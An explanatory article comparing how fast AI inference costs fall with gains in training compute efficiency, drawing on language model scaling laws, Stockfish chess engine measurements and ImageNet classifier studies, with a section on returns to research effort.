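# Falling AI inference costs compared with gains in training compute efficiency

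## What the two rates measure

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, pay for computation at two stages. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. During inference, the finished model produces answers, code or other output users request. Both stages have become cheaper for a given quality of result, and researchers have tried to measure how fast.

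Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists the best-known estimate for training efficiency, by Ho and colleagues (2024), at 3x a year. This means that each year a developer needs about a third of the computation to reach the same level in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For inference, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year. An earlier measurement by Epoch AI ranged from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. The training figure measures changes in the number of arithmetic operations, while the inference figures measure changes in dollar prices, which depend on chip prices and profit margins as well as on software.

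Both kinds of figure hold capability fixed, which in practice means a set score on a benchmark, a standard collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare old and new models. This restriction matters because the best model available is usually not the cheap one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell.

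Training compute efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training computation produces, so a 3x gain means reaching the same capability with a third of the computation. Runtime efficiency is how much work of fixed quality a trained model does per unit of computation when in use. Both measure computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Some authors also multiply training computation by the efficiency gained since a reference year to get effective compute, a single measure that combines the two.

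### What a task costs

Providers charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The price per token is easy to look up, which explains its popularity in studies of falling prices, but a user cares about the cost per task, and that depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes along the way. It breaks down as follows:

**cost per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token × dollars per usable FLOP × markup**

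*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a closely related identity for dollars per token, with separate terms for model size and FLOP per parameter. The version here adds the number of tokens and the provider's margin.

Tokens per task vary widely now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, used about 5 million to reach a similar score in December. The cost of reaching that score fell only about 3x, which implies that the price per token roughly tripled, so token prices alone would have suggested that costs were rising. It is at least as easy to make the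 opposite mistake and underestimate costs, since a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. Developers reduce the token count by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

FLOP per token depends mostly on how many parameters the model uses. Better training methods, better data and distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, let a smaller model match an older, larger one. Pruning removes parameters after training, and a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Sparse attention also reduces FLOP per token by relating each token to only some of the text before it.

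A usable FLOP is an operation that the chip actually performs for the model. Its price depends partly on the cost of the chip's theoretical capacity, which drops with each hardware generation. Software can lower the price further by raising utilisation, the share of that capacity the model uses. Chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data, so providers process many users' requests together and manage memory so that more requests fit on a chip. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, keeps the number of operations roughly the same but makes each one cheaper, though the full benefit requires chips built for low precision.

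Markup is what the provider charges beyond the cost of the computation. Competition pushes it down, most of all for open-weight models, because any company can download their parameters and sell access to them. A lower markup saves customers money but doesn't change how much computation a task takes.

Tokens per task, FLOP per token and utilisation depend on software, while chip prices and the markup do not. The factors multiply, so small changes in each can produce a large change in price. Suppose that in one year the tokens for a task fall 1.5x, the FLOP per token fall 2x, chips become 1.4x cheaper per FLOP (the rate that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume), and competition reduces the markup 1.2x. The price of the task then falls about 5x, with software contributing a factor of 3. All the numbers except the chip figure are invented, but a 5x fall in price and a 3x gain in software efficiency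 can both describe the same year's progress.

### From training gains to runtime gains

The difference between training compute efficiency and runtime efficiency is harder to account for than hardware and markup. A 3x gain in one need not mean a 3x gain in the other. Converting between them takes two approximations, both from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

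For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Running a model with N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. (For a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters in use.) Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, for a total of 6N FLOP per training token. A training run on D tokens then costs

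**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

The 2N approximation leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, where the omission hardly matters. In their formula, the ratio of the omitted part to the rest is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model. For a model of width 8,192 reading 100,000 tokens, that ratio is about one, and the true compute per token is about double the approximation. 2N is therefore an underestimate for coding agents that work through very long texts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) retains the extra terms, whose share shrinks as models grow.

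A developer must also decide how to divide training compute between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each as the square root of compute. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. By the formula above, the two runs used about the same compute, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and at 2N it needs 140 billion FLOP per token, compared with 560 billion for Gopher. This work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating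 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant because of an empirical coincidence, which is that a model's error falls at almost the same rate with more parameters as with more data.

With D = 20N, training compute is C ≈ 120N², so the best model size is proportional to the square root of C. If better software cuts the training compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of k, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, the model that reaches this capability is √k times smaller and takes √k times less compute per token to run. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from model size instead, so that a model Z times smaller is Z times more efficient at runtime and Z² times more efficient to train.

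The ratio of training tokens to parameters can change, however. Suppose a new method makes each parameter as effective as h old ones and each training token as effective as g old ones. Reaching the old capability with the least training compute then takes h times fewer parameters and g times fewer tokens. Training compute falls by a factor of h × g, which is k, while the compute needed to run the model falls by a factor of h. That factor is the square root of k if h and g are equal, and the full k if the gain is entirely in parameters.

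| Training gain (k) | Runtime gain, even split (√k) | Runtime gain, all in parameters (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.7x | 3x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 10x |

The 10x row comes from Epoch AI's essay, which reviews the published estimates, allows for the later stages of training, and puts the yearly gain at about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. A training gain of 3x a year yields at most 3x at runtime by this route, so a 5x fall in prices must come partly from chips, markup or techniques that help only at runtime. A gain of 10x could explain all of a 5x to 10x fall, but neither gain is close to explaining a 900x fall.

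The square root is fairly well supported. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent relating model size to compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Using the lowest estimate would change the 3.2x to 2.9x. Kaplan and colleagues' older rule, in which model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, would give 5.4x.

Much less is known about how the gain splits between parameters and data. The table omits the case where the whole gain is in data, in which h equals 1 and the compute-optimal model does not shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson take the measured gains in parameter efficiency to be an order of magnitude smaller than those in data efficiency, small enough to neglect. The Epoch AI essay reports a decomposition that also attributes more of the gain to data, but its author, who worked on the decomposition, considers it weak evidence because the confidence intervals were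 very wide and minor changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

Developers can get around this by overtraining, which means training a model on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to obtain a small model that is cheap to run. Suppose training data become three times as effective, parameters do not improve, and the developer keeps the training budget the same. Under the same scaling law, with both exponents at 0.35 (close to the fitted values), a model about 3.6 times smaller reaches the old level of error. So a 3x gain can reduce the compute needed to run a model by more than 3x, provided it is not also counted as a saving in training. The range from √k to k applies when developers use the whole gain to make training cheaper, which many have good reason not to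 do.

Quantization after training, caching text the model has already processed, and using smaller models for easier requests all make a system cheaper to run but not to train. Eth and Davidson weigh these techniques against the square-root effect, which favours training, and expect training and running efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates. Their figure for running language models comes from an informal analysis of prices, in which the number of tokens per dollar at equal performance had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. They think this is probably too fast as a measure of software progress, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins contribute to the trend. They think the 8-month doubling time for training is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and they settle on about six months for both.

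### Yearly factors, halving times and orders of magnitude

Papers report the same trend in different units. If a cost falls by a factor of g each year, it halves every 12 × log 2 / log g months and falls by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

| Fall per year | Halving time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
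| 40x | 2.3 months | 1.60 |
| 900x | 1.2 months | 2.95 |

Yearly factors make differences look larger than they are. A fall of 900x a year amounts to 9.8 halvings and a fall of 3x to 1.6, so by this measure the first is about six times as fast. Totals over long periods mislead in a similar way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold decline in list prices, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Over those four years and eight months, that averages 3.9x a year, which is less than any of the inference figures above because it compares list prices without adjusting for the newer model being far better.

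Yearly rates are less reliable when calculated from short periods, because the conversion raises the observed change to a higher power. The 3x saving on FrontierMath over eight months becomes 5.2x a year, which is harmless. But the Epoch AI essay also mentions Grok 4 and GPT-5, which perform similarly. GPT-5 was released about a month later and trained with about a fifth of the compute. Converted the same way, that would be an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year.

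### Returns to research effort

The two rates also matter for how fast AI might improve itself. Once AI systems can do AI research, software that halves the compute needed to run them lets the same chips run twice as many, which doubles research effort. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

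Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month, in a field where two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months there are two researchers on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers. The pair finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing at that pace, every doubling arrives sooner than the last. Suppose instead that it takes six papers. Now they need three months, the doubling after that needs four and a half, and progress peters out. At four papers, exactly twice the original number, each doubling takes two months indefinitely, and this is the case r = 1. (The three-paper case corresponds to an r of about 1.7, the six-paper case to about 0.6.)

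The argument is therefore over whether r exceeds 1. If it does, AI systems that improve AI software would produce accelerating progress without any additional chips, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows, though not necessarily at once. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, they calculate a roughly 30-fold improvement within the first year.

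Most of the data on r concern training, but the number of copies that fit on a chip depends on runtime efficiency, so the conversion worked out above can determine whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes a conversion of this kind. It starts from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, and lowers that figure to about 1 on the ground that a 4x gain in training efficiency brings a 2x to 4x gain in runtime efficiency. It then raises the figure by a guessed amount, to between 1 and 2, to account for distillation, quantization and other techniques that improve runtime efficiency.

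## Chess engines: the same strength from less computation

In chess, researchers can measure runtime efficiency directly instead of converting from training gains. Programs have played rated games under the same rules for decades, and anyone can run an old program against a new one to see how much more computing time the old one needs to play as well.

Players' strength is expressed as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

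**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* quotes ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, had a rating of about 2850.

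A chess engine chooses a move by searching a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, then works backwards, assuming that both sides pick their best option. It skips any branch it has already found to be worse than an alternative. Even so, Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading open-source engine, examines 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020).

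Searching more positions makes a chess engine stronger, with diminishing returns. Hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, measured this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) by playing Stockfish 8 against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and repeating the match for twelve successive halvings. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions per move to 8.7 million, lowered the engine's rating by 14 Elo points, and the last, from 8,500 to 4,300, lowered it by 335. A 50-point improvement therefore saves a little computation for a weak engine and a great deal for a strong one.

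### Old and new engines on equal terms

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found from rating lists that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. She attributed roughly half of this to hardware, but called the estimates very noisy. When one rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, ratings rose by 120 points on average. Subtracting estimates for the other changes left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of speed, compared with a common estimate of 60 on chess forums. The evidence that software mattered was firmer. On equal hardware, the engine Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006.

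Elo points alone don't show how much computation better software saves. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure this. He was concerned that developers tune engines for the computers of their own time, so a new engine might look much more efficient on a new computer than on an old one. He proposed two matches, one to measure how little computation the new engine needs to beat the old engine on the old engine's hardware, and another to measure how much the old engine needs to compete with the new engine on new hardware.

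For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older engines. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994, and that modern software had reduced the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude. He repeated the work in 2021 using recorded speeds for Stockfish on old machines, which moved his estimate from 1994 to 1997. PC engines did not reach Kasparov's level on contemporary hardware until about 2006.

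In the 2021 measurements, Stockfish 8 needs to search roughly 100,000 positions per move to play at a 2850 rating. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*, so it covered 100,000 in half a millisecond. The 2850 figure is only loosely comparable to Kasparov's rating, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

The second direction was harder to test. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the size of the gap couldn't be measured. He then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times the computation to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster over the same period,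 so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

Hippke put the hardware share of the Elo gain at 30% to 50%. The range is wide because the total gain depends on the opponents. Stockfish 13 led Stockfish 3 by 631 points when Stockfish versions played each other, but by 379 on a rating list that included many engines.

He ran only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and expected longer ones to give the same result. Later data from the Stockfish project suggest otherwise. Its wiki page *Useful data* compares Stockfish 14 with Stockfish 17, which came out in July 2021 and September 2024 according to Computer Chess Index (2026). In games with 10 seconds per side plus a small increment, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time to play equally well. In games six times as long, it needed about 16 times as much. Stockfish 17's lead at equal time was almost identical in the two cases,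 165 and 164 points. But quadrupling Stockfish 14's time recovered 124 points in the short games and only 76 in the longer ones, so closing the same gap took more computation. (The 16x figure is an extrapolation. The longer tests went up to 8x, where Stockfish 17 was still 46 points ahead.)

| Older and newer engine | Years apart | Computation saved at equal strength | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
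| PC engines of about 2006, Stockfish 8 | 10 | 100x to 1,000x | 1.6x to 2.0x |
| Stockfish 3, Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32x | 1.5x |
| Stockfish 14, Stockfish 17 (short games) | 3.2 | 6x | 1.8x |
| Stockfish 14, Stockfish 17 (longer games) | 3.2 | 16x | 2.4x |

All of these yearly rates are below the 3x estimated for pretraining and far below the rate at which language model prices have fallen. They also vary with the level of play, much as the measured fall in token prices varies with the level of performance.

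### Where the gains came from

Much of the improvement came from searching fewer branches. Engines can safely skip branches that are provably worse, but they also use rules of thumb to drop moves that only look bad and to search promising ones more deeply. These rules vary widely in value. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records estimates that Stockfish's developers added to its code. The estimates were 2 Elo points for razoring, which cuts short the search of positions that look hopeless, and 60 for singular extensions, which search further ahead when one move stands out as much better than the rest.

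Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions an engine examines. To search 49 moves deep from the starting position, counting each side's move separately, Stockfish 10 examined 121 billion positions and Stockfish 17 examined 357 million, a factor of 338. That ratio overstates the gain in efficiency, because a heavily pruned search to a given depth can miss more. Stockfish 14 examined 62 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach that depth, but needed only 6 to 16 times as much time to match its play.

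Developers could find hundreds of small improvements because volunteers supplied the computing needed to test them. *Stockfish Progression* says Gary Linscott created Fishtest in early 2013 to play modified versions of Stockfish against the current one on volunteers' computers. Developers accept a change only if it passes a statistical test over many games. One search change in May 2026 took 434,784 short games to pass its first stage, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026). It won 111,417 games and lost 110,528, an advantage of about 0.7 Elo points. By the wiki's rule for short games, running the engine a third of a percent faster would give the same gain. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points a year in the five years to 2021, by the Stockfish team's count.

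The largest jump came in August 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Until then, its evaluation function was a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. Developers trained the network on millions of positions, each labelled with its score from a moderately deep search. The network therefore learned to estimate in one step some of what the engine would otherwise have to find by searching.

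This made each evaluation slower. According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the new version searched about half as many positions per second as the old one, but it still played better in the same time. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* gives a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89 over 40,000 games on eight. Older tests on the wiki imply that eight times the thinking time added about 390 points in games this short. On that scale, a gain of 93 points is equivalent to running the old version about 1.6 times as fast, so the old formula would have had to evaluate roughly three times as many positions as the network to play as well.

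The network needs only about twice as much computation as the formula, partly because the engine recalculates only a small part of it after a typical move. The network's inputs record which pieces stand on which squares relative to the king, and most of its parameters connect these inputs to the first layer. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the engine keeps the first layer's totals in memory, subtracts the contribution of the piece's old square and adds that of the new one. It then recalculates only the small later layers. The forum discussion *Don't understand NNUE* explains that the engine has to rebuild the totals when the king moves, because every input tied to the king changes. The network is also quantized to small integers, which ordinary processors can handle many at a time.

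When the developers later switched off the updating to measure its effect, speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second and the engine lost 68 Elo points. They had initially saved more time by using the network only when material was fairly balanced and the handwritten formula otherwise. This hybrid added about 20 Elo points, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. By 2024 the network was good enough for the Stockfish team to remove the handwritten formula.

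### Returns to research effort

Fishtest also keeps a daily record of how much testing went into Stockfish, which is unusually good data for estimating r, the returns to research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a standard model from growth economics:

**growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ**

Here A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder as the engine improves, λ describes how much extra research input speeds up progress, and r is λ divided by β. They estimated A by converting 255 Elo measurements into efficiency, at about 99 Elo points per doubling, and measured I by the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day. Their version of the model allows for sudden jumps to account for NNUE.

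They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, each time Stockfish's efficiency doubles, the project needs about 2.3 times as many tests a day to keep improving at the same rate. Progress would sustain itself if r were at least 1. The estimate is below that, but a 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

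The estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. That calculation is valid only if both have grown steadily for long enough to reach a balance, which they had not, so Erdil and colleagues prefer the lower figure. They also found a statistically significant association between more testing and faster progress (p = 0.004), but not between research spending and productivity in the US economy as a whole. Causation might run the other way, however, if volunteers run more tests when there are promising ideas for improving Stockfish.

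Converting Elo to efficiency at a fixed rate adds more uncertainty, because the Elo gained from doubling computation depends on the length of the game. Their rate implies an 82x gain for the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, whereas Hippke measured 32x in fast games. If they overstated progress in that proportion throughout, r would be about 0.65, though longer games would raise that estimate.

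The count of tests also leaves out research done elsewhere. NNUE came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its training data came increasingly from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a larger neural network that runs on graphics processors. The Stockfish team trained version 14 partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and used over 100 billion for version 18, in January 2026. If this outside effort grew faster than the number of Fishtest tests, the true r is lower than the estimate.

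### Chess as a model for language models

Leela's role also makes chess less useful as a test case for separating runtime compute from training compute. A classical engine needs almost no training compute beyond the games used to tune it, so its gains are runtime gains. Since 2020, part of the improvement has come from distillation, which moves some of the computation into training. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network.

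Ease of testing is a bigger difference between chess engines and language models. A chess developer can detect an improvement of less than one Elo point from games that last seconds. Testing a new way of pretraining a language model requires training models, and results from small trials may not hold at full scale. Chess engine development is more similar to work on serving software or quantization, where developers can change a finished model and measure its speed and accuracy within hours.

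Some readers of Christiano's proposal doubted that chess could provide much evidence about AI. One argued that choosing chess for its long, steady record biases the sample towards fields that progress through many small tricks, and away from fields where one idea cuts the computation by many orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that finding the same rate of return in several fields would still be evidence about neural networks, even if the improvements were different.

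Neural networks also make it harder to separate software from hardware. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a Pentium from the 1990s, and that it lost strength faster on slow machines. An old computer might not have enough memory to run a large network. Stockfish can run on a 1990s desktop, so testing new software on old hardware gives a clear result, but there may be no equivalent test for a language model designed around modern accelerators.

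## Image classifiers: training and running costs on one task

The chess record covers runtime efficiency but contains almost no information about training. For image classifiers, neural networks that name the object in a picture, researchers have measured both training and runtime efficiency at the same level of accuracy. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, of which about 1.28 million photographs are for training. A network's top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which its first guess is right, and its top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five guesses is right.

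The reference point is AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the training compute at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

### Training compute at AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They trained most of the networks themselves, using public code and its suggested settings, and counted the compute each network used to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). By 2019,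 the compute needed had fallen 44x, which they give as efficiency doubling every 16 months, or 1.7x a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11x cheaper over the same period.

These are the networks that held the record for training efficiency at some point:

| Network | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Training compute saved | Operations per image saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
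| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3x | 0.38x |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11x | 1.35x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21x | 5.5x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25x | 5.5x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44x | 2.0x |

Only the last column affects the compute needed to run the finished network. AlexNet took 4.3 times as much compute as GoogLeNet to train to this level, but GoogLeNet takes 2.6 times as much to run. EfficientNet-b0 needs almost three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2 but holds the training record because it learns in a fifth of the epochs. Of its 44x gain, a factor of 22 comes from faster learning and only a factor of 2 from using fewer operations per image.

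The 44x figure depends on choices of method. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x and the doubling time about 18 months. Many of the newer networks first matched AlexNet at epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x. But developers had tuned the newer networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so tuning them for that goal would have increased the gain.

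Training costs fell much faster than the number of operations required. Training compute fell about 10x in four years at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015 that gets 92.9% of images right within five guesses. In DAWNBench, a public competition, the cost of training to that accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The drop in cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip's capacity. Language model prices combine the same factors, so a large difference between price and FLOP trends is not unique to language models or to inference.

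### Running cost at the same accuracy

Hernandez and Brown focused on training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of using them. They call their investigation of inference shallow, and it made only one comparison at each accuracy level.

| Accuracy level | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44x, doubling every 16 months | 18x in 5 years, doubling every 15 months |
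| ResNet-50 | 10x, doubling every 17 months | 10x in 3.5 years, doubling every 13 months |

Inference efficiency improved slightly faster than training efficiency in both rows, at 1.7x to 1.9x a year compared with 1.6x to 1.7x, but the difference is too small to mean much. The training figure for ResNet-50 is also only approximate, since a tenfold gain over four years would be a doubling every 14 months, not 17. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same work, concludes that training and inference efficiency "might improve at similar rates", which is about as much as two comparisons can support.

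The two rates come from different networks, though, and no single network achieved both the full training gain and the full inference gain. The 18x inference gain belongs to ShuffleNet, but the version in the training table reduces compute per image by only 5.5x. The 18x figure must refer to a smaller version, which would need more training to reach the same accuracy. At ResNet-50's level of accuracy, the training figure comes from EfficientNet-b1 and the inference figure from the smaller EfficientNet-b0. A developer who wants to minimize training compute picks a fairly large network and stops early, while minimizing inference compute means training a small network for longer. Overtraining a language model involves the same trade-off.

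It also means the square-root rule for language models doesn't fit here. A 16-month doubling time gives a training gain of about 13x in five years. Under the rule, the runtime gain would be 3.7x, far below ShuffleNet's 18x. The rule assumes that developers scale parameters and data together, but ImageNet is a fixed dataset that developers can train on as many times as they like. ShuffleNet's developers also designed it for phones, where runtime compute matters most.

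### Techniques that make a classifier cheaper to run

Most of the computation in these networks is convolution, in which small filters slide across the image to detect patterns. Each layer receives a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers that each record one feature, and produces a new stack. An ordinary convolution has a separate filter for each pair of input and output channels. With k × k filters, M input channels and N output channels, it takes k² × M × N multiplications at each position in the image.

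A depthwise separable convolution, the main idea in MobileNet, splits this into two steps. It first applies one filter to each input channel separately, for k² × M multiplications, and then mixes the channels at each position, for another M × N. The cost relative to an ordinary convolution is

**1/N + 1/k²**

With 3 × 3 filters and 256 output channels, this reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of about 8.7. Nearly all of the remaining multiplications are in the mixing step. ShuffleNet reduces them by dividing the channels into groups, mixing only within each group, and then shuffling the channels so that the next layer combines different ones.

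Both designs also reduce the compute needed for training, because training uses the same convolutions. The reduction is smaller if the leaner network learns more slowly, as ShuffleNet does compared with EfficientNet.

In architecture search, a program tries many candidate networks and keeps those that score best. EfficientNet, which came from such a search, was 1.8 times as efficient to train to AlexNet's level of accuracy as ShuffleNet v2. But Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, not the search. A developer who trains hundreds of candidates to find one that needs little compute to run is using more compute in development to save compute in use, which may well be worthwhile for a network with millions of users.

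Pruning reduces the compute needed to run a network but slightly increases the compute needed to train it. The developer still has to train the full network first and usually trains the pruned one a little more to recover lost accuracy.

Other techniques mainly help training. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network so that it can learn in larger steps, and it cut the compute needed to match the accuracy of Inception, an earlier network, by 14x. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train. Neither technique removes convolutions from the finished network, though a network that learns better can also be smaller. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44x gain to these two techniques along with sparsity, architecture search and better choices of network size. They ran few experiments to separate the effects, so how much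 each contributed is mostly a matter of judgement.

### A nine-month doubling time

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated training efficiency from published results instead of retraining old networks. They collected 124 models with their accuracy, training compute and number of training images, and fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy:

**accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)**

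**C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)**

**D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)**

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the two factors are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

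The year terms represent better algorithms. One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, so algorithms take about eight months to improve results as much as doubling the compute would. Erdil and Besiroglu average over many refits to resampled data and get 8.95 months, equivalent to 2.5x more compute a year. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from 10x down to 1.4x a year, and includes the earlier figure of 16 months.

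Almost all of the measured progress was in the use of compute, and the year term for data is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results don't show how much less compute the networks needed to run, because the formula has no term for model size. Erdil and Besiroglu replaced model size with compute, which gave a better fit. The formula therefore can't separate networks that need fewer operations per image from networks that learn in fewer epochs.

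They give two reasons why their rate is faster than 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Older designs can reach it with moderately more compute but might need an enormous amount to match a recent network, so progress looks faster when the target is harder. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and only 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure reflects the model's formula more than research progress. With ImageNet's data alone, the formula limits a 2012 network to about 86% however much compute it uses, and near such a ceiling a tiny improvement saves a vast amount of compute. The choice of target also can't explain most of the difference from 16 months, because the model gives 7.7 months even at 60%, which is roughly AlexNet's accuracy.

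Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason is that retraining an old network with modern software makes it look better than it was, which hides some of the progress since. This is plausible for details such as the starting values of the parameters, which Hernandez and Brown believe were better in their version of AlexNet than in the original. It is less convincing for faster software libraries, which Erdil and Besiroglu also cite, because a library that performs the same operations faster doesn't change the number of operations.

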